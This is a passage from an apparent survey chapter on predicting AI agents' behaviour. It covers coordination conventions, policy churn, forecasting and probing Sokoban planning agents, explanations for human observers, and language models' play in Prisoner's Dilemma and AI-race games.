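More capable models are not reliably better at this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2, removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

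The researchers also asked models to write a program that plays both roles, then paired programs from different attempts. The programs often used alphabetical order to choose a convention. This puts "cat" before "dog" and "off" before "on", but some programs put "on" first or treated off and on as 0 and 1. The order of the animals reverses in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Programs that each follow a seemingly obvious rule may therefore choose opposite conventions.

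As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same short set of principles, which told them to avoid any convention that had an equivalent alternative. In the cat and dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles helped less with written programs, and they made the models too cautious in games where the players could have developed a convention during play. Like Other-Play, the principles work only if the developers agree to use them.

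### Policy churn

A strategy can also change from moment to moment within a single training run. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action and preferring the one with the highest estimate. It measures the share of situations in which a network update changes the preferred action.

In a typical run of DQN, the method from the Atari tests, a single update of the network changed the preferred action in about 10% of situations. Such a run makes about ten million updates, so the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times. More than 50 specialists, asked how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, gave a median answer of 1,000.

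Most of these changes do not seem to be improvements. Late in training, when the agents' scores had levelled off, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per update. This happened even in Pong, where the agent already played about as well as possible. Changes were more common when the best actions had similar estimated values, because a small shift in the estimates could then reverse their order. Changes became much rarer when the researchers replaced the deep network with a simple linear function for the rest of training, probably because updating a deep network on a few recorded moves also alters its estimates in many other situations.

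The churn can help an agent learn by leading it to try different actions. In many games, agents learned well without any deliberately random moves. But churn also makes an agent's individual moves harder to predict from an earlier copy. After one update, a DQN agent prefers a different action in roughly one situation in ten, even though its average score might not have changed.

### Comparing two runs move by move

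Cross-play compares results. To compare the choices of two trained agents instead, one can average the difference between their action probabilities over the same situations. Unlike a comparison of scores, this does not depend on how much one agent's results vary from game to game. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_A ‖ π_B) = Σ_a π_A(a | s) ln [ π_A(a | s) / π_B(a | s) ].

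Suppose that in some situation, agent A chooses left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while agent B does the reverse. Then

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the agents had the same probabilities, the result would be 0. Averaging over the situations that the agents visit gives a single figure for two runs, and a low figure means that the runs behave consistently.

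The KL divergence becomes infinite if A sometimes chooses an action that B never chooses. Zhang and colleagues used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each agent with the group's average and is always finite. They pooled the situations from eight agents' games and calculated how much the agents' action probabilities differed in each. For the self-play agents used in fictitious co-play, the average divergence was 0.242 in Asymmetric Advantages, 0.261 in Cramped Room, 0.281 in Forced Coordination, 0.377 in Counter Circuit and 0.384 in Coordination Ring.

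This ranking matches that of the gaps between self-play and cross-play scores that Gessler and colleagues found with ordinary training, which were 0, 2, 61, 104 and 118 points. The two teams each trained their own agents, and five layouts are too few to establish a rule, but the match suggests that agents tend to lose more points together on layouts where they act more differently. The loss is far from proportional to the difference in behavior. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents' choices differed noticeably, yet separately trained agents lost nothing by playing together. In Coordination Ring, the divergence was about 1.6 times as large, and they lost more than half of their points.

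## Sokoban: predicting an agent's next moves

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle game in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. The levels in the experiments below have four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares.

Because Sokoban has no opponent or partner and normally involves no chance, an observer has to predict only the agent. Most levels have more than one solution, so an observer may be sure that a good agent will finish a level but not know its next move. This is a small-scale example of Vingean uncertainty. Mistakes are permanent, so a good agent has to work out much of its route early, and an observer may be able to find that route before the agent follows it. Programs can also generate hundreds of thousands of levels,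 enough to test a forecast on levels that were not used to make it.

### Forecasting five moves

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, then trained separate networks to predict what each agent would do.

- MuZero learns a world model, which is a network that predicts how the game will respond to a move. Before each move, it searches through simulated continuations in this model, much as AlphaZero does with the real rules.
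- Thinker also learns a world model, but it learns for itself how to plan with it.
- DRC has no world model and no search procedure. It has a memory that it updates several times before each move, and it solves more levels when it has extra time, as if it were planning.
- IMPALA, one of the algorithms from the Atari tests, has no world model and shows no sign of planning. The version used here also has no memory.

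The forecaster receives the current position S_t and the agent's current move A_t, and estimates

P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, …, A_{t+5} | S_t, A_t).

A forecast counts as correct only if all five moves are right. A random guess among the four directions would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. In a second task, the researchers coloured a random empty square blue, which did not affect the game, and the forecaster had to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The forecasters learned from up to 50,000 recorded moves and were tested on 10,000 others.

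For MuZero, the forecaster predicted all five moves correctly 40% of the time. This rose to 87% when it was also given MuZero's plan, meaning the continuation that the search had examined most. If every move were equally hard to forecast and errors were independent, accuracy per move would be about 83% without the plan and 97% with it. Forecasts based on the plan can still be wrong because MuZero searches again before each move and may choose a different one.

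Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, the forecaster instead received the activity of the network's inner layers, which moderately improved its forecasts of moves but did not improve its forecasts about the blue square. The square had no effect on the reward, so representing it would have done little to help these agents. MuZero and Thinker had an advantage here because Chung and colleagues had trained these two agents' world models to reproduce everything on the screen.

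IMPALA's result shows that forecasts can improve without more information. IMPALA's inner layers depend only on the current position. The agents always chose their most probable move, so in an ordinary level that position already determines everything IMPALA will do. The layers must have helped by presenting the position in a form that was easier to learn from. The unaided forecaster's errors came from its own limits, not from randomness in IMPALA's play.

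For an agent with memory, the current position may not be enough. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines exactly what a forecaster needs to know about the past. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if, for every sequence of future observations,

P(future actions | future observations, h) = P(future actions | future observations, h′).

A forecaster needs to know only which group of equivalent histories the agent's history belongs to. A player who always chooses rock has one group, while a player who rotates through rock, paper and scissors has three, one for each possible next move. DRC may act differently on the same board depending on what its memory holds, so someone who sees only the board may not have enough information to predict its next moves.

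### Running the agent in a simulation

Chung and colleagues also forecast DRC and IMPALA by simulation. They trained a world model alongside each agent, let the agent play five steps inside it, and gave the forecaster the result. These forecasts were even better than the ones based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. As in the objection that anyone could predict Deep Blue by working through its computations, a person who can run the agent can predict it without understanding it. But the method also requires a good model of the agent's environment.

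MuZero and Thinker were the most predictable from their inner states, while DRC and IMPALA were highly predictable by simulation. The study does not show which agents are easiest to simulate, because the researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker. Simulating five steps of an agent that plans five steps ahead requires a model that stays accurate for ten steps.

To see what happens when the world model is poor, the researchers repeated the experiment in three ways. They used a much smaller model, which let a box pass through a wall. They had the game ignore 25% of the agent's moves at random. Finally, they displayed the character up to one square away from its true position.

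In these conditions, move forecasts based on MuZero's or Thinker's plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can still form a plan with a faulty model and then follow it, while a simulated agent receives faulty images unlike anything in its training and may react in ways it never would in the real game. For the blue square, neither approach was consistently better. This part of the study used only one agent of each kind, instead of three, and all the agents played badly when their displayed position was wrong.

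### Finding a plan inside DRC

Nobody told DRC to plan or gave it a procedure for doing so. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in its memory, which holds 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of three layers. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a score for each possible answer k,

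l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w_k is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score wins. One probe forecasts the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and another the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can also answer "never".

A probe this simple has only 160 weights, so it can hardly work out a solution to the level by itself. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board, and it did far worse. They measured success with the F1 score,

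F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and R is the share of actual cases it finds. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because the agent never uses most squares again and a probe could do well by always answering "never".

When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, its memory kept updating and the probes' forecasts kept improving. In some levels, the arrows decoded from the memory first traced a route that would not work, then switched to one that would.

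*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar probe could forecast at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Other agents may reveal much less about their future. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), a classifier that read the inner activity of small networks scored 0.984 at detecting a present opportunity for contact but only 0.629 at forecasting contact within five steps (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1).

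DRC's plan also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. These circles mostly occur at the start of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to walk in circles to gain time for planning, so an observer can expect circles when a level is hard and the plan is unfinished.

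### Whether the plan causes the moves

A probe can forecast moves from information that the network never uses. To show that a plan causes the moves, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the moves change too.

Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to its memory of a square at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent then solved the level by the long walking route in 90% to 99% of cases and by the long pushing route in 56% to 81%. With random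 weights of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

These levels were easy, and each offered two similar solutions. Taufeeque, Quirke and their team tested about 24,000 cases from hard levels, with a more precise intervention. If h is the network's activity and p the probe's weights for the desired answer, the smallest change that raises the answer's score to at least α is

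h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h).

For each probe, the table shows how well it forecasts and how often using it to edit the agent's memory changed the agent's action as intended. The best case counts an edit as a success if any of the alternative directions or choices worked.

| What the probe forecasts | F1 score | Intended change, average | Intended change, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
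| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps, but neither gives much control over what the agent does. The evidence that a plan causes the agent's behaviour is strong only for the plan for pushing boxes. Even changes to that plan often failed when they would have left a box stuck, and the agent usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering.

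Changing the planned steps worked almost every time on the handmade levels, far more often than on the hard levels. One likely reason is that Bush and colleagues changed many squares along a route, while the tests on hard levels changed only the square where the agent or box currently stood. The rest of the memory still held the old plan.

### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the network. DRC's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number usually means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from that square.

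The network begins by marking possible moves next to the boxes and targets. Fixed patterns of weights then extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two ends meet. The weights extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner. Where a path hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it. If two directions are marked on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

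The researchers tested this account by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels erased does not alone explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also changed the agent's next action by writing to the channels directly. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes.

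The paper concludes that the probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also relied on channels that merely tend to vary with the plan. The results for the agent's steps support this well, but the evidence for boxes is weaker because the gap is within the margins of error and the probe already had a strong effect. The paper's description is also incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation. However, the researchers found the same main mechanisms in four networks from other training runs.

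A person who knows the mechanism can predict a general property of the agent's play. The training reward favours short solutions, but the path channels do not record a path's length. DRC usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two paths, which someone who knew only the reward would not have expected.

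### How well people predict agents

People usually see only an agent's behavior, perhaps with an explanation of its choices. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's choices. They showed 124 people with no background in AI 14 decisions by an agent in a simple strategy game. Before seeing each choice, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack.

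One group saw only the choice. A second also saw maps of the game features that had most influenced the agent, a third saw bars showing how much reward of each kind the agent predicted from each option, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. When everyone described at the end how the agent made decisions, the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none. All eight people who noticed that the agent was excessively cautious about harming its allies had seen the reward bars.

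Participants' accuracy in predicting single choices varied widely between decisions and did not improve with experience. For some decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some participants said they had struggled to combine so much information. People can therefore learn about an agent's general tendencies from explanations without getting better at predicting its next move.

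In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) had more success with a simplified version of StarCraft II in which the agent had four actions. Their explanations trace how an action leads to a goal. One explanation, for example, is that the agent builds supply depots instead of barracks because more depots will help it destroy enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the diagram of causes by hand, and the program learned the strength of each connection.

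The study had 120 participants, divided equally among four groups. Participants watched five short clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, earning two points for a right answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
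| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from either. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations gained very little by predicting. The scores barely changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", so people must rarely have chosen it. The averages therefore correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 without. Explanations had no significant effect on how much people trusted the agent.

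A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added to the explanations the later action that the current one makes possible, such as attacking after training soldiers. It reports that these explanations did better than causal explanations alone or no explanation in a study with 90 people and three scenarios.

The follow-up also trained small decision trees to imitate agents. A tree with only one end point per action predicted the StarCraft agent's next action 97.4% of the time, but a similar tree for a simulated walking robot was right only 68.0% of the time. Simple rules can predict some agents' actions very well, although high accuracy is easier to reach when an agent has only four actions and often repeats one of them.

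### Forecasts for unfamiliar levels

The results of Chung and colleagues do not show whether a forecaster that does well on new levels of a familiar kind would also do well on a different kind. They tested their forecasters on new recordings, but from the same kind of levels as in training. They also trained new agents and forecasters for each of the three harder conditions, so neither faced an unexpected change.

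DRC can still plan in some unusual levels. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent forms sensible plans with extra boxes, or when walls appear and disappear, but these examples don't show how often it succeeds. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced the last part of their network, which accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares including the outer walls, with probes that read the next move. On levels outside the training set, the modified network solved 45% of those within the original size limits, 19% of those too large in one dimension and 13% of those too large in both. The larger levels may also have been harder in other ways. In simple zigzag corridors, where only the length of the route changed, the network solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on those 16 by 16 or larger.

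An observer could not have predicted this limit from the agent's record on ordinary levels. The mechanism gives a better idea of it, because a path has to remain stable in memory while the network extends it. In the 2025 study, the researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, and the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares.

The StarCraft experiment included a mild test of the same question for people. Four of the eight clips showed behaviour that participants could explain with a chain of causes they had already seen, and the other four required them to combine several chains. Participants did slightly worse on the second kind. But all the clips came from the same agent in the same game, so they are weak evidence of how people would do if the game itself changed.

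A forecaster can make the same kind of mistake as the CoinRun agents. If it learns only from levels with the coin at the right end, it may predict that the agent will go to the coin, and its forecasts will look accurate until the coin is placed elsewhere. A simulation uses the agent's actual policy, so it would avoid this problem if the world model can represent a coin in an unfamiliar place.

A forecaster who can't run an agent or look inside it can still consider several explanations of its behaviour at once. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a method that writes many small programs that could explain an agent's behaviour and gives more weight to those that fit the behaviour observed so far. In one example, a robot picks up a toy, and ROTE keeps two programs as plausible explanations, one for tidying the toys into a bedroom and one for placing them on chairs, until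 later moves favour one of them. In CoinRun, a method of this kind could give similar weight to "go to the coin" and "run right", and an observer would then know not to rely on either.

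## Language models in strategic games

The Sokoban agents learned one game by playing it. A language model works from a written description of a game, but it may still have a recognisable style of play, such as cooperating often or retaliating quickly.

A language model playing a game should respond to changes that can affect which move is best, such as a different opponent or a shorter game. It should ignore changes that leave the incentives as they were, such as a new story about the same payoffs, a translation, or new names for the actions. A model can therefore fail by changing its play too little or too much.

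### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Many of these studies use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows a common set of payoffs, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is always the better choice in a single round. But two defectors get only 1 point each, when they would have received 3 each if both had cooperated.

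Repetition changes this because the other player can retaliate. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability p, so it lasts 1/p rounds on average. The opponent plays Grim Trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Against this opponent, the expected scores are

always cooperate: 3/p

always defect: 5 + (1/p − 1) = 4 + 1/p.

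Cooperating is better when p, the chance that the game ends after each round, is below ½. At p = 10%, cooperating scores 30 points on average and defecting scores 14. At 25%, the scores are 12 and 8. At 75%, they are 4 and about 5.3, so defecting is better even against an opponent that responds to one defection by defecting in every later round. Game theorists call the influence of possible later rounds on current choices the shadow of the future.

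### Seven tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments with these payoffs. In six of them, one model from Google and one from OpenAI played against ten hand-written strategies, including Grim Trigger and one that chose at random. Two of those six used the older models Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other four used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the hand-written strategies.

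Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player met every other player once. Strategies that scored above average had more copies in the next phase. For each move, a model received the rules, the probability that the game would end and the match's recent moves, and it wrote a short reason before choosing. It had no memory of earlier matches. The models made 31,949 decisions in all.

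The table shows how often the newer models cooperated and how often they forgave, meaning they cooperated again right after the opponent defected against their cooperation.

| Tournament | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave | GPT-4o mini forgave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 85.2% | 87.6% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 25% chance of ending | 76.8% | 87.1% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
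| 75% chance of ending | 2.2% | 95.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | 11.0% | 23.4% |
| 10%, mostly language models | 92.5% | 95.7% | 9.1% | 47.3% |

GPT-4o mini cooperated and forgave more than Gemini in all five tournaments. Among the older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo also cooperated more than Gemini 1.5 Flash, in about 80% of rounds compared with 63% or 47%, depending on how likely the game was to end. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, cooperated about as often as GPT-4o mini but forgave 62.6% of the time. After successfully exploiting an opponent, it went back to cooperating 64.7% of the time, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4o mini and 15.9% for Gemini.

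The ranking of the models was therefore much more stable than their rates. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among other language models as among hand-written strategies, even though the game had the same chance of ending. Someone who had measured its forgiveness in one group of opponents could have predicted that it would be more forgiving than Gemini in another, but not by how much.

When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, GPT-4o mini hardly changed its rate of cooperation. This was reasonable, because cooperating with an opponent that retaliates still scores better than defecting at 25%, though not at 75%. At 75%, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew from two copies to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and had no copies left by the third phase.

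In the tournament Payne and Alloui-Cros ran with a 75% chance of a match ending after each round, three quarters of GPT-4o mini's matches ended after one round, so the results mostly show how it opened a game. It had only six chances to respond after an opponent exploited it, and it retaliated in five of them. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore go too far in describing its play as unconditional cooperation.

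The models' written reasons suggest why they differed. Two other language models classified a 10% sample of these reasons. Gemini referred to the length of the game in more than nine out of ten, and OpenAI's models did so in about three quarters. Gemini once cooperated in the 75% tournament after miscalculating that the match would last four rounds on average, rather than 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such cases as evidence that the reasoning produces the move. The example is suggestive, but the same internal process could produce both the reason and the move. A stronger test would be to edit the reasoning and see whether the move changes, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent's plan.

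Each tournament ran only once, so the populations could have risen and fallen differently in a second run. The models may also have sampled at different temperatures, since the researchers set the temperature to 0.7 for GPT-4o mini and left it at the default for Gemini. All the models received the same instructions, so the tournaments cannot show whether these styles would persist if the wording changed.

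### The same payoffs in a different story

Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2 to play four games, using several background stories. One story was about a meeting between chief executives, and another was about friends talking to find a compromise. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results for these two stories, with 300 trials for each combination of model, game and story. The table shows how often the models cooperated in the business story and in the friends story.

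| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → almost 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

To measure stability, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence D between a model's action probabilities in the two stories:

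R = 1 − D / ln 2.

A model that plays the same way in both stories scores 1, and one that always switches from one action to the other scores 0. GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, based on the rates in the table.

The friends story may contain real information, because friends are more likely to cooperate. That could justify the change in the Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to match the other player's choice. It cannot justify the change in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always earns more. In Snowdrift, it would be a reason to cooperate less, because the best reply to a cooperator is to defect. The models may instead have taken the story as a hint to care about the friend's points too. People also respond to such hints, and psychologists have found that they cooperate at different rates when the same Prisoner's Dilemma has a community label or a market label. Anyone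 predicting GPT-4's choice would therefore need to know the story as well as the payoffs.

GPT-3.5 had the highest stability score of the three models, mainly because it rarely cooperated in either story. In Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating always earns more, it cooperated in only 19% of the business trials. Despite its stability, it played this game worst of the three, while GPT-4 made the best choice every time in both stories.

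Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the rates off published charts rather than running the models themselves, so the figures are approximate. Even after they reduced all the effects by 30% as a precaution, friends cooperated about 31 percentage points more than executives on average. The 30% is arbitrary, not an estimate of how inaccurate the charts were. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may react less to the story.

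### English and Vietnamese

Translating a game's instructions should not change the game itself. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) compared English and Vietnamese instructions for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

The study's clearest results come from a public goods game played by three copies of the same model. In each of ten rounds, every player decides whether to pay 10 points into a pot, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally among the three. If r = 2, a payment of 10 returns 6.67 points to each player, so the payer loses 3.33 and the other two gain 6.67 each. If all three pay, each gains 10.

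All three models contributed more when r was higher, in both languages. When instructed to be selfish, they contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language. When they were instructed to be cooperative, the difference between languages reached 29 percentage points, with more cooperation in English. GPT-4o showed the largest difference and Mistral Large almost none. The paper's conclusion that English substantially raised cooperation in all the models contradicts its result for Mistral Large.

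The average for each round comes from only six to ten runs per model. The study also used one translation per language, so differences between languages may come from the particular wording rather than the language itself. Rewording the instructions in English might have changed the results just as much.

Huynh and colleagues' results for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to use. In the main text, they report that Vietnamese instructions led to more defection, but in the appendix they report that English led to the most defection and Vietnamese to the most unconditional cooperation. The payoff tables are also inconsistent. In the table with all payoffs divided by ten, the two payoffs for when one player cooperates and the other defects are swapped, which would make it a different game if the models received it in that form. The study gives reasonable evidence that translation can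 change a model's play, but not that any language makes models more cooperative in general.

### Letters instead of action names

Researchers can also replace the names of the actions. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did this in a game about a race between AI companies. In each round, each company chooses to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moves it forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also earn more points in that round. After at least five rounds, the race ends at a random time and the leader receives 100 points. However, the leader may then lose everything, with probability

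q = q_max × (unsafe rounds / all rounds),

where q_max is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If q_max is 0.9 and the leader chose unsafely in three of nine rounds, the risk is 30%.

Before interpreting a model's choices, the researchers tested whether it could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 97.4% of questions about the rules correctly and always looked up the payoff for a single round correctly. But it could reconstruct the current state of the race only 37.0% of the time, update it after a move 22.2% of the time and calculate an expected payoff 16.7% of the time.

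The researchers then gave Qwen the game in several different stories, with the letters P and Q in place of "safe" and "unsafe". When P stood for safe, the model played differently in six of the stories than it did with an abstract description. When Q stood for safe, none of the stories changed how it played. The largest difference was 34.0 percentage points over a full race, and 16.7 points when the model made choices in the same saved situations. The gap probably grew during full races because each choice affected the situations that followed.

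Pham and colleagues warn against reading this as a change of strategy. In the comprehension check for this experiment, the model updated the state correctly only 12.5% of the time and scored the end of the race correctly 17.2% of the time. They also alternated the meanings of the letters from one repetition to the next instead of testing every combination, so some of the difference may come from the repetitions. The result shows that the model's answers depend on irrelevant letters, much as other models' chess evaluations depended on how the board was turned, but a model that understands the game might not have the same problem.

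### Recognising current models by their play

In the same study, several newer models played the race with the ordinary action names. The table shows how often these models and 340 people chose the unsafe action in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
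| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The researchers trained a small decision tree to identify a player's group from five rounds of play, choosing among eight groups (the seven in the table and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). It was right 38.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It correctly identified 96.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's games but only 33.2% of people's, because people played in many different ways. Some models therefore have a recognisable style in this game, while others are hard to tell apart.

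A model's average rate of unsafe choices may not show how it plays. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafely in almost every round when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so someone who knew the risk could predict its choices well. Its average of 33% depends on how often the researchers used each risk level, which makes it a poor guide to any particular race. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but the researchers found its choices hard to predict from the state of the race.

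These styles were also easy to override. The researchers added a sentence to the instructions describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from most cautious to boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 81.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Although following such an instruction is not an error, a style measured without a description is a poor guide to how the model will play with one.

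Pham and colleagues consider all these comparisons exploratory. They ran the full comprehension test only on Qwen, so the newer models may have understood the race much better or had similar trouble with it. They also did not test whether the newer models' choices depend on the letters.

### A fixed depth of reasoning

A model might keep its style because it recognises the type of game and gives a familiar answer, without working out what to do in the specific case. Teo (2026) argues for this explanation in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

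Teo's first test was a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who doesn't think about the others might pick 50. A player who expects the others to pick 50 picks ⅔ × 50 = 33.3, and one who expects them to pick 33.3 picks 22.2. Game theorists call these levels 0, 1 and 2. Players with unlimited reasoning would pick 0, but people pick about 37 on average.

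The second test was a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Each player has 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in 360 combinations of settings. Most settings were technical, such as the temperature and the precision of the model's stored numbers. Teo included only three versions of the wording: neutral, cooperative and competitive.

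In the number game, larger models mostly chose lower numbers, as if they reasoned further. The exception was the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, which answered 44.44 at every temperature. This is ⅔ × ⅔ × 100, so the model may have started from the highest allowed number instead of the average guess, which doesn't fit the levels that Teo uses. Precision made no difference on average in the public goods game, but in the number game the 3-billion-parameter model answered about 0.9 with its parameters stored in four bits and 44.5 with eight bits.

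People contribute less over successive rounds of the public goods game. In the data that Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game could continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when told that it was playing the last round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature, even though nobody could punish it any more. Teo concludes that the model responds to the kind of game but does not reason backward from the end.

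This result may arise partly because each group consisted of identically configured copies of one model. Human groups mix people who contribute little with people who match what others give, so when a few hold back, the others give less too. Teo found that the 32-billion model also adjusts to others, giving roughly half a token more for each extra token the others give on average. In groups of identical copies, there may have been few low contributions to bring the others down.

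Competitive wording made the smaller models contribute more and the larger models contribute less, so it had no effect on average. A forecast based on that average would have been wrong for both groups.

The paper is a working draft on a single family of models from 2024. Teo also notes that Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games and found that models did defect in the last round of a finite game. The failure to look ahead to the end may therefore be a limit of smaller models rather than of language models in general.

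### Restraint under a deadline

Knowing when the game will end can have a much larger effect in a richer game. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. The simulation scores each action on an escalation scale that reaches 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. An "expanded nuclear campaign" scores 725 and a "final nuclear warning" scores 950.

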